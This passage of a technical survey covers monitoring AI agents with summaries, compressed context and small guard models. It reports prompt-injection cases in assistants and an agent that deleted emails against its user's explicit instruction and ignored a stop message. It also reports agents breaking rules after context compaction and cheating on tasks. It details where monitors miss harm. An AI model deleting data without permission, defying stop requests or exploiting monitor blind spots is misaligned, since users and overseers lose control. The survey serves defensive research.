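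A similar problem affected Ask Gordon, an assistant in Docker Desktop, a program for running software in self-contained packages. Developers may never look at the metadata that comes with these packages. According to The Hacker News (2026), instructions in the metadata could lead the assistant to expose details of the developer's system, including installed tools, settings, accessible folders and network layout. The security company Pillar Security discovered a second flaw, which involved metadata on Docker Hub, an online library of such packages.

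Docker fixed both flaws in version 4.50.0. SecurityWeek reports that the assistant now blocks the route through which the data could leak and asks for explicit confirmation before it runs a tool. The confirmation step lets the user stop an attack without seeing the hidden text in the assistant's input, but only if they notice that the proposed action has little to do with the original request.

GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, read comments that GitHub does not display on the finished page. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes how Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, used this flaw to obtain access keys for Amazon's cloud and information about undisclosed software bugs. Mayraz could also influence the answers Copilot gave to other users.

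GitHub now filters the text its coding agent receives, removing characters that the website does not display before the model can read them. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* explains that this is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection. GitHub also limits the agent to the repository it is working in and withholds passwords and keys unless someone has specifically made them available to it. These limits reduce what an injection could expose if the filter misses it.

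## Summaries and compressed context

A sanitizer follows fixed rules, so an operator can predict what it will delete. Summaries are harder to predict because the language model that writes them selects different details from each text, usually for their relevance to the task rather than to safety. Developers also use "compression" for four different things, which affect the acting model and the monitor differently.

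| Kind of compression | Who reads the short version | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Summary written for a monitor | The monitor, while the acting model has the full record | Evidence of harm |
| Summary that the acting model works from | The acting model and any monitor placed after the summary | Facts, conditions and warnings in the source |
| Context compaction | The acting model, for the rest of the session | The user's earlier instructions |
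| Learned compression into vectors | The acting model | Cues that normally lead it to refuse |

As with cleaned web pages, a passage missing from the monitor's summary is most dangerous when the acting model still reads it. Context compaction shortens the session itself, including the user's requests. In learned compression, a separate encoder model turns the input into lists of numbers called vectors, which the acting model reads in place of tokens. These vectors aren't readable text, so a guard model that needs text has to check the input before it is encoded.

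### How hierarchical summarization works

Some harms are visible only across many interactions. A user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after it gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer in October 2024.

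A language model first reads one interaction, meaning everything sent to Claude and everything Claude wrote back. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens that cover what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.

The system then collects these summaries, usually all of one user's. At 300 tokens each, 400 summaries would total 120,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. The model writes a report that breaks down the user's activity by type, analyzes possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. Anthropic's staff use the level of harm to choose which reports to read. If a reviewer agrees that a report points to a violation, they read the original text of the cited interactions and of a random sample of others.

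The instructions tell the model to flag any clearly harmful use, so it can report harms that nobody listed beforehand. In one case it flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list did not cover.

The method still requires a model to read every interaction once. Reading a 200,000-token interaction costs $2.00 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.02 with GPT-6 Luna, so operators have a strong incentive to use a small model for this step.

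### Whether summaries raise detection

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a computer's firewall. Nine language models attempted the tasks in an isolated environment, and four of them also served as monitors. At each step the monitor read the task and the agent's reasoning and action, and an alarm at any step counted as a detection. On average the monitors detected 77% of the tasks.

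The test of hierarchical summarization was smaller, with two monitors and one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet. Reading step by step, the monitors detected 76.9% and 75.0% of this agent's tasks. Summarization raised detection by up to 13%, and the newer monitor improved more. The agent attempted each task only once, so a 13% gain is roughly five to seven more detections out of 52.

All 52 tasks were harmful, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Most runs took only eight to ten steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about the method's main purpose, which is to find patterns across hundreds of interactions.

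Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, offer a larger set of about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some, a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, and in others an injection arrives through a tool. One monitor they tested works in two stages, like hierarchical summarization, but the first model picks out quotations instead of writing a summary, and a second model scores them. Using exact quotations prevents the first model from misstating what happened, but it can still leave out the important part.

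The results depended heavily on whether a monitor judged what the agent did or only what it had been sent. Monitors that judged actions ranked harmful records above harmless ones about 95% of the time for spread-out requests and 99% for injections. Monitors that judged only the incoming messages did so 52% of the time for injections, barely better than guessing. The harmless records contained the same injections, but in those records the agent had refused to follow them, so the incoming text did little to distinguish the two groups. A summary that describes only what an agent received would have the same weakness.

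Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the request was spread over several messages. Hierarchical summarization produces a report on a user's overall activity, which can lead to a warning or a ban but usually comes too late to stop a particular action.

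Other systems for detecting misuse spread across conversations avoid prose summaries. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related conversations from past traffic and, in rare suspicious cases, gives the most relevant groups to a second monitor. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this method balanced detections and false alarms better than judging each conversation alone and detected misuse earlier, but it did not solve the problem.

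*Magnet* (2026) reduces each session to a fixed checklist of the capabilities the assistant's output has demonstrated. A ticked item stays ticked, so a long stretch of harmless sessions can't crowd out earlier evidence. But this method discards anything not on the checklist.

### Why the first summarizer matters most

In hierarchical summarization, the model that writes the report reads summaries instead of the original interactions, which reviewers open only after a report raises concern. If the first summary omits a harmful act, a more capable model at the next stage can't recover it. Detection therefore depends on the first summarizer, even if its developers trained and tested it only to write good summaries.

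Anthropic tested its summarizer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff compared summaries with the originals, from both real use and internal tests, and rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. But these are averages over a mixed sample. If one interaction in 100,000 is harmful, all the harmful ones could be among the 2% with incomplete summaries, and the average would hardly change. The share of harmful interactions with complete enough summaries would be more informative.

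The effect of omissions also depends on how often the evidence appears. Suppose that a summary keeps any given sign of harm with probability k, and that the signs are in n separate interactions. The chance that at least one of them survives is

1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

If k is 50%, a single sign is lost half the time, but at least one of ten signs survives 99.9% of the time. A click farm produces hundreds of similar interactions, so even poor summaries would probably reveal the pattern. An agent that sends one file to the wrong address during a long day's work leaves only one sign.

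This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that omissions are independent. If a summarizer treats a certain kind of act as routine, it may leave out every instance. A monitor that reads the full record can also miss a single detail, as Martin and Roger found with long transcripts. Whether a summary makes this worse depends on whether it omits such details more often than a monitor overlooks them in the full record.

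### Guard models trained on shortened conversations

An operator can also shorten a conversation without rewriting it. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, deleted the assistant's replies and listed the user's messages word for word. This cut the average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to about 175 in the two simpler formats.

Kim trained three guard models on 779 conversations, some with full transcripts and others with one of three short formats. The short formats were a bulleted list, a numbered list and a layout resembling Python code. The table shows each model's recall, averaged over three training runs, on a benchmark of 2,037 conversations in which users try to get around a model's safety rules over several turns.

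| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard trained on bullets, the best combination of model and short format, had much higher recall than Qwen3Guard trained on full conversations. But recall fell in the other eight combinations, and LlamaGuard lost at least 50 percentage points in every short format. Nemotron trained on full conversations had the highest recall overall. Models trained on a mixture of all three short formats did worse than those trained on the best single format.

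Qwen3Guard's results differ by 60 points between bulleted and numbered lists that contain the same words, so the format itself must have caused the gap, not missing information. An operator would therefore have to test each guard model with the exact format it will receive, and measure its false-positive rate as well as its recall.

Kim leaves out the assistant's replies on the grounds that harmful intent is mostly in the user's messages. This makes sense for the benchmark's conversations but would not work for agents that read outside content. In the hotel example, a monitor given only the traveler's messages would miss both the injection on the web page and the email the agent wrote in response.

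### Instructions lost in context compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

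Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account on his blog. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. This is her own diagnosis, and she was still unsure about part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she says she had deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed some.

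*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a compaction step at 100,000 tokens. The agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it did afterward in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent made unauthorized deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%), compared with two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

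In one session the summary also redefined the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions. The agent would have appeared to be following instructions to a monitor that read this summary. The monitor would have needed the user's original message to recognize the violation.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing instruction causes the violations. Chen gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do something the rule forbade. No model carried out the request when it had the full history. After a single compaction, the models did so in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

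Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none after Chen restored them. It also followed the rules in a long history without compaction, so session length was not the cause.

In another experiment, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, the three acting models broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs. When either of the other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote it, the rate was 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. An operator who tests only the acting model could therefore miss the main source of the violations.

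The studies differ on how often summaries drop instructions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the summaries kept an average of 17% of instructions. The researchers had inserted each instruction once into a history of about 100,000 tokens. In two of the three test sets, they had made this history by joining separate conversations. For instructions that were already part of real programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

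Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much higher figure, 81%, in 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code. Better summarizers may partly explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or open models. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements for what the agent should build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

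Ordinary performance tests can miss such losses. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed with how often the context was compacted. An agent can check its progress by looking at its files, but the rules were only in the conversation. The missing rules did not explain the cheating in these tests, because it started before the first compaction.

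Several measures reduce the loss. Chen found no increase in violations when the rules were in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, because compaction leaves that message intact. Copying the rules back into the session after each compaction also kept violations at zero and added only about 47 tokens. Allowing longer summaries helped too. The rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit, but only 23% of the time with a 15-word limit.

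Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect instructions from the user's messages and add them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, and the acting model followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. But an agent can disobey an instruction even when it is preserved. In the inbox experiment, when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

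### Why models refuse less after compression into vectors

In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it receives them as vectors. They used two kinds of encoder. An In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) turns any text into a fixed number of vectors, while ARC-Encoder produces more vectors for longer texts. The table shows how often four models refused 156 harmful requests.

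| Acting model | Encoder | Refused as text | Refused as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC-Encoder | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Encoder | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusals also fell by 5 to 42 percentage points for all four models on two public benchmarks. The models almost never refused harmless requests, compressed or not, so compression did not simply make their behavior erratic.

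Nguyen and Lin attribute the drop to the encoders' training, which teaches them to preserve the meaning of a text but doesn't reward them for preserving the features that prompt a model to refuse. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary text to recognize activations that precede a refusal. Harmful requests that a model refused as text scored high on this probe, but after ICAE compression they scored below zero, much like requests the model would answer.

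Compression may also affect activation probes used as monitors, because most are trained on ordinary text. The probe in this study correctly showed that the model was no longer about to refuse. A probe meant to detect harmful requests might still work on compressed input, but its developers would have to test this.

The researchers partly repaired the damage. They measured how an ICAE's vectors change when a request comes with a note saying the request violates safety guidelines. They then added this change to the vectors of new requests, mainly where a small classifier detected harmful intent. At the strongest setting, Mistral 7B v0.2's refusal rate on one benchmark rose from 16.5% to 57.5%, the same as its rate for ordinary text. The repair works only with a fixed number of vectors, so it cannot be used with ARC-Encoder, which caused the large drop in Llama 3.1.

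Nguyen and Lin deliberately made their experiment harsh by compressing the entire request, whereas most systems of this kind compress only long documents and leave the user's request as text. The models are also small and fairly old. Even so, in both their experiment and Kim's, preserving what a text says was not enough to preserve how a model responds to it. Qwen3Guard did well on bulleted lists after training on them, but the encoders had no safety training.

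### Summaries that link back to the record

When a summary links to its sources, a reviewer can check it against the original. Transect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, builds such links into reports on long agent runs. Language models divide a run into phases and label what the agent was doing, and each label links to the relevant part of the transcript (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., *Transect*, 2026). The tool also marks every compaction, so a reviewer can see whether the agent's behavior changed afterward. In one example, the agents generated 13 million tokens and the main agent's session went through eight compactions.

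The labels can be wrong. Transect can have several models label the same passage and show how much they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that models can agree on a wrong label. Checking whether a label is correct requires comparing it with a reliable answer, usually from a human expert.

Links to the original record can help automated monitors as well as people. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, group parts of a record by activity and keep the original text and location of each part. A conventional program does the grouping, so no language model rewrites the evidence. They tested the method on 100 real programming sessions in which the monitor had to find a decision that the user should check, such as deleting saved data. Seven of eight models scored higher at identifying the decision with this method than when reading the original record. Claude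 Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.378 to 0.480. The test covered important decisions in general, not only harmful ones.

Links are less useful for finding omissions, because an event missing from the summary has no link. The random sample that Anthropic's reviewers read can reveal such events, but only for users whose reports have already raised concern. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical at this scale and a possible threat to privacy. Under this procedure, harmful acts missing from the first summaries are most likely to go unnoticed when the rest of a user's activity looks harmless.

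## Small models as monitors

An operator can save money by using a smaller model as the monitor instead of giving the monitor less to read. Researchers often call such a monitor weak, but it can be weak in several ways. It may have few parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), accept only short texts, have been trained on too narrow a range of examples, or lack information about the user's task. A larger model helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the others, so an operator should find out what is wrong with a monitor before paying for a larger one.

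### Fewer parameters

Small guard models do nearly as well as larger ones on familiar tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores across seven sets of prompts, where F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. A guard model with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 90.9 out of 100 and one with 4 billion averaged 92.1, the two highest averages among the open guard models compared. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.4 points of the best model in its comparison. Larger models in that comparison did not always score higher.

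F1 can hide differences that matter in practice, because it depends on the share of harmful cases in the test set, which is far higher than in real traffic. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

Size has a clearer effect when the models are otherwise alike. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before answering, found that larger versions of the same guard model consistently detected more unsafe content. Guard models built on Alibaba's Qwen generally did better than those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, so comparing models across families can make size look less important than it is.

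A monitor's performance also depends on whether it judges prompts or replies. On each of the three benchmarks in *HaloGuard 2.0* that include both, guard models of the same size scored lower on replies. An operator who chooses a small output monitor by its scores on prompts may therefore overestimate how well it will perform.

Small and large guard models also tend to fail in different ways. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how guard models' verdicts on an agent's actions changed when the user's request was in another language. Every significant loss of recall was in a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In models with 12 billion or more, every significant change was an increase in false positives. The paper describes this as a tendency rather than a threshold, because several small models also blocked too much. Operators can notice extra false positives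 through blocked tasks and complaints, but they may never learn of a missed attack.

A theorem also limits what monitors can guarantee if they use much less computation than the acting model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that check prompts before a model reads them, run much faster than the model, and cannot inspect its internal workings. The theorem assumes that harmless prompts are varied and that there are cryptographic puzzles, called time-lock puzzles, that are quick to create but take a certain minimum amount of computation to solve. Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no such filter can tell the two sources apart.

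This limit differs from the one based on total variation distance, which applies when processing has removed information from the text. Here the information is still in the text, but the filter can't do enough computation to use it. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a guarantee covering every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful requests a filter would miss with an ordinary model.

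### A short reading window

A model's reading window is the longest text it can process at once. With the 512-token window described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a 6,000-token web page has to be split into twelve pieces. If the operator treats the page as suspicious whenever any piece triggers an alarm, each piece is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-positive rate f per piece and n pieces, and assuming that the errors are independent, the share of harmless pages flagged is

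1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At 1% per piece, this is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4% of harmless pages. The table shows how the result changes with window size and overlap. Some operators overlap windows so that a sentence cut in two by one window appears whole in the next.

| How the monitor reads a 6,000-token page | Pieces | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048-token windows, no overlap | 3 | 3.0% |
| 512-token windows, no overlap | 12 | 11.4% |
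| 512-token windows, each overlapping the next by half | 23 | 20.6% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because pieces of the same page often have similar wording and layout. If false alarms cluster on certain pages, fewer pages are affected. With twelve pieces per page, the share of pages affected must be between 1%, if all the false alarms fall on the same pages, and 12%, if no page has more than one.

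The operator can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then probably miss more injections. To flag only 1% of harmless pages, it could flag no more than about one harmless piece in 1,200. A monitor that judges pieces separately can also miss evidence spread across them.

Reading only the first window avoids the extra false alarms, but a monitor with a 512-token window would read less than 9% of the page. If the acting model reads the whole page, most of what it reads is unchecked. A monitor with a longer window can read the whole page at once, but Martin and Roger found that even leading models missed dangerous actions more often in long transcripts.

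Commercial screening services also have limits. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) list the limit for detecting prompt injections as 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 in July 2025 and 65,536 since August 25, 2026. A 25,000-token documentation page has fit within the limit only since August 2026. Its real-time streaming mode has no token limit. According to Google Cloud, the service also skips files larger than 4 MB and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text for malicious links.

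How a service reports an oversized input matters as much as the limit itself. When the limit was 2,000 tokens, an older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection would be less accurate on longer texts and that the service would not return an error. An operator could easily have mistaken the result for that of a full check. According to the current version, the service reports that it skipped the check.

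Microsoft Azure's *Prompt Shields* accepts up to 10,000 characters per call for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for documents, or about 2,500 tokens each. Longer inputs produce an error. The error is easy to notice, but if the operator's software ignores it and carries on, the input goes unchecked.

A specialized monitor is not always cheaper than a small general-purpose model. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI services, splits long prompts to fit Azure's limit. Its *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* says that Azure bills for every 1,000 characters and gives an example price of $0.38 per 1,000 of these units. Checking a 6,000-token page, or about 24,000 characters, would take three calls and cost about 0.9 cents at that price, compared with 0.06 cents for input to GPT-6 Luna.

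### Narrow training

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. The study covered fifteen detectors with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and two general-purpose language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, prompted to act as judges.

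Two of the three tests used tool outputs from simulated agent environments. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while τ-bench has customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline. For each task, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without running a language model, so every output was harmless unless Liu had planted an injection. Liu then replayed the same calls with injections and labeled any output that differed from the clean version as injected. The third test, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and programming answers with injections inserted.

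The table shows results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The second column gives false positives on clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold. The last three columns give recall after Liu set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless material in that test.

| Monitor | Harmless outputs flagged by default | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
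|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | not measured | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
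| Llama judge | not measured | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, rankings on these two tests were unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.01 (1 means complete agreement and about 0 means no relationship). Even between the two agent environments, τ was only 0.28.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It gave many harmless outputs high scores, including the highest possible score for a message confirming a password change, so a threshold high enough to let 99% of harmless outputs pass also let nearly every injection through.

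A single false positive can stop an agent's whole task. PIGuard at its default threshold would have stopped 59.8% of the clean AgentDojo tasks, and ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1%. Even a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% per output would stop about 18% of tasks with twenty harmless outputs, if its errors were independent.

Tests on ordinary text would have missed these false positives. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Rankings by false-positive rate were much more consistent between the two agent environments (Kendall's τ = 0.67). An operator can therefore learn more about false alarms from another agent's tool outputs than from ordinary prose, but recall is harder to predict from someone else's test.

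Liu traces these differences to training. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The attack texts in Liu's main BIPIA test were not in that data, but the emails, tables and code answers surrounding them had the same form as those in the training inputs.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs that contained one of these texts and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. With only nine new texts, the comparison is small, but it shows no large advantage from having trained on an attack text.

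In both agent environments, Horizon-Labs (308 million parameters) was the best detector and had higher recall than either judge. It was trained on inputs like those that agents read, including five public collections of injections placed in documents and tool responses. Liu searched these collections and found no exact copies of the test attacks, although the search would have missed paraphrases. Prismor, the largest detector with 1.5 billion parameters, did well on AgentDojo but poorly on τ-bench.

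Horizon-Labs also has a context window of 2,048 tokens, versus 512 for PIGuard, and Liu cut longer inputs to fit most detectors. But two other detectors with 2,048-token windows did much worse, so the window alone doesn't explain Horizon-Labs's lead. Only Horizon-Labs and PIGuard published enough about their training for Liu to check, so the explanation is less certain for the other detectors.

Real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones, so the exact rates will differ in use. Liu's recall figures are probably optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance and the thresholds were set on the same harmless outputs used in the test, whereas a deployed monitor's threshold has to be set before the traffic arrives.

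### How the format of a text affects a monitor

Liu also found that removing markup can reduce detectors' false alarms. READMEs, the introductory files of software projects, often contain HTML tables, badges and links. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages in their original form and 5.6% after Liu stripped the markup. For ProtectAI v2, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Tool outputs showed a similar effect. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall at the default threshold barely changed. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and changing that label from "other" to tool result cut its false-positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%.

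Poor detectors were still poor after these changes. With the field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. The cleaner format lowered the scores of many harmless outputs, but enough of them still scored as high as the injected ones to keep detection rates low.

For other threats, some of the evidence is in the markup. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that detects phishing websites by examining their text, links and images. The researchers compared three formats for the page text and kept the rest of the agent the same.

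| Format | Phishing sites detected | Alarms that were correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 91.1% | 92.7% | 6,590 |
| Markdown | 91.4% | 92.6% | 3,873 |
| Plain text | 86.8% | 91.2% | 3,312 |

Markdown used 41% fewer tokens than HTML and gave almost the same results. Plain text saved only another 561 tokens per page, but the agent missed about 47 more phishing sites in every 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing all structure removes useful cues, such as headings and links. The loss might be greater for a monitor that reads only text, since this agent could also look at screenshots.

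The two studies are compatible. A README's badges and tables have little to do with whether it contains an injection, but a link on a phishing page may lead to the site that steals the password. An operator can therefore remove formatting that is irrelevant to the threat, but should keep link destinations for a phishing monitor. Acting models also followed injections most often when the input was plain text, so the small extra saving over Markdown may not be worthwhile.

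### Too little context about the task

A detector that reads only a tool output can't compare it with the user's request. An instruction to send a payment might be part of one task and an injection in another. Liu gave both judges the request along with the output, and they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the two agent environments. This is respectable for models not specifically trained as detectors, but each check takes far more computation than a small classifier.

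The judges did much worse on BIPIA, where some injections change how the assistant answers the user's question instead of making it take an action. Liu's instructions to the judges were mostly about actions, and the study did not test other wording. A general-purpose model can therefore have the necessary context and still miss a threat because the operator's instructions don't cover it. The guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested had a similar gap because they had no category for prompt injection.

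Adding context can also make a small monitor worse. Liu gave Sheltron the user's request through a part of its input meant for trusted text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, its false positives on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may not have been trained to handle a request in that position.

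A model that can follow a conversation benefits much more from reading the earlier messages. Pramod and colleagues had the same open model, Gemma 4 26B, judge an agent's latest action in two setups. In one, it read only the agent's current message, and in the other, it also read everything that came before. The false-positive rate was no more than 10% in both.

| What the monitor read | Recall for harmful requests spread over several messages | Recall for injections |
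|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Whole conversation so far | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Providing the full history improved recall by 16 to 18 percentage points without changing the model. But rereading it at every step is expensive, as the earlier twenty-step example showed. An operator with a fixed budget may have to choose between a larger monitor that reads little of the history and a smaller one that reads more.

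### Requests that the acting model would answer

A monitor adds little protection when it flags a request that the acting model would have refused. It matters most for harmful requests that the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately for these two groups.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared versions that varied in how explicitly they stated the harmful aim. People and language models checked that the aim stayed the same. The main acting model, Gemma 4 31B, answered far more of the least explicit versions than of the most explicit ones. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.

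The study tested four guard models and three monitors that read the acting model's activations. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows recall on the least explicit versions. The acting model answered 340 of these and refused 307.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
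| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. An overall recall figure can hide this difference. When requests stated their aim plainly, the attention probe flagged 94% of them overall but only 68% of those the model answered.

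A larger guard model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The largest in the study, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, had almost the same recall for both groups in the table. But on the plainly worded versions, it caught 78% of the refused requests and only 39% of the answered ones.

Karne attributes this to the acting model and the monitors both using explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a less explicit request makes the acting model less likely to refuse and the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. To test this, Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on explicit and less explicit versions of a request. Adding that difference to the activations, without changing the text, raised the share of answered requests that the guard model flagged from 26% to 100%.

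This also explains why activation probes did no better than most of the guard models. If the acting model doesn't represent a request as harmful, a probe has little to detect. Monitors often missed the same requests, which limited the benefit of combining them. When Karne counted an alarm from either monitor in a pair and held the pair's total false-positive rate to 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

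Retraining was more effective. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness, which raised the model's recall on answered requests from 24% to 98%. Training on the same requests without the reworded versions raised it to only 42%. The retrained guard model also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests that varied in the same way to the training data reduced these false positives, and recall was still 89%.

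A common way to reduce false alarms is to train the guard model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In this case, that training eliminated the improvement on benchmarks the model had not seen in training, because the model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless.

Monitors of agents also flag harmful requests that the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues created records in which an agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step. Even when told to judge the agent's actions, most of the models they tried as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these records. The researchers had allowed for a false-positive rate of 10%. These flags might still alert the operator to a user with bad intentions, but they don't prevent any harm, because the agent has already refused.

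When requests were spread over several messages, monitors that judged actions raised their first alarm within the useful period in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful, often during preparatory steps. An operator who blocks at the first alarm would sometimes stop an agent too soon, but waiting for stronger evidence might mean acting too late.

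An operator can measure how much protection a monitor adds by running the acting model on a set of harmful requests and calculating the monitor's recall only on those the model answers. The result applies only to that model, since another model would answer different requests.

### Program analysis as an aid to weak monitors

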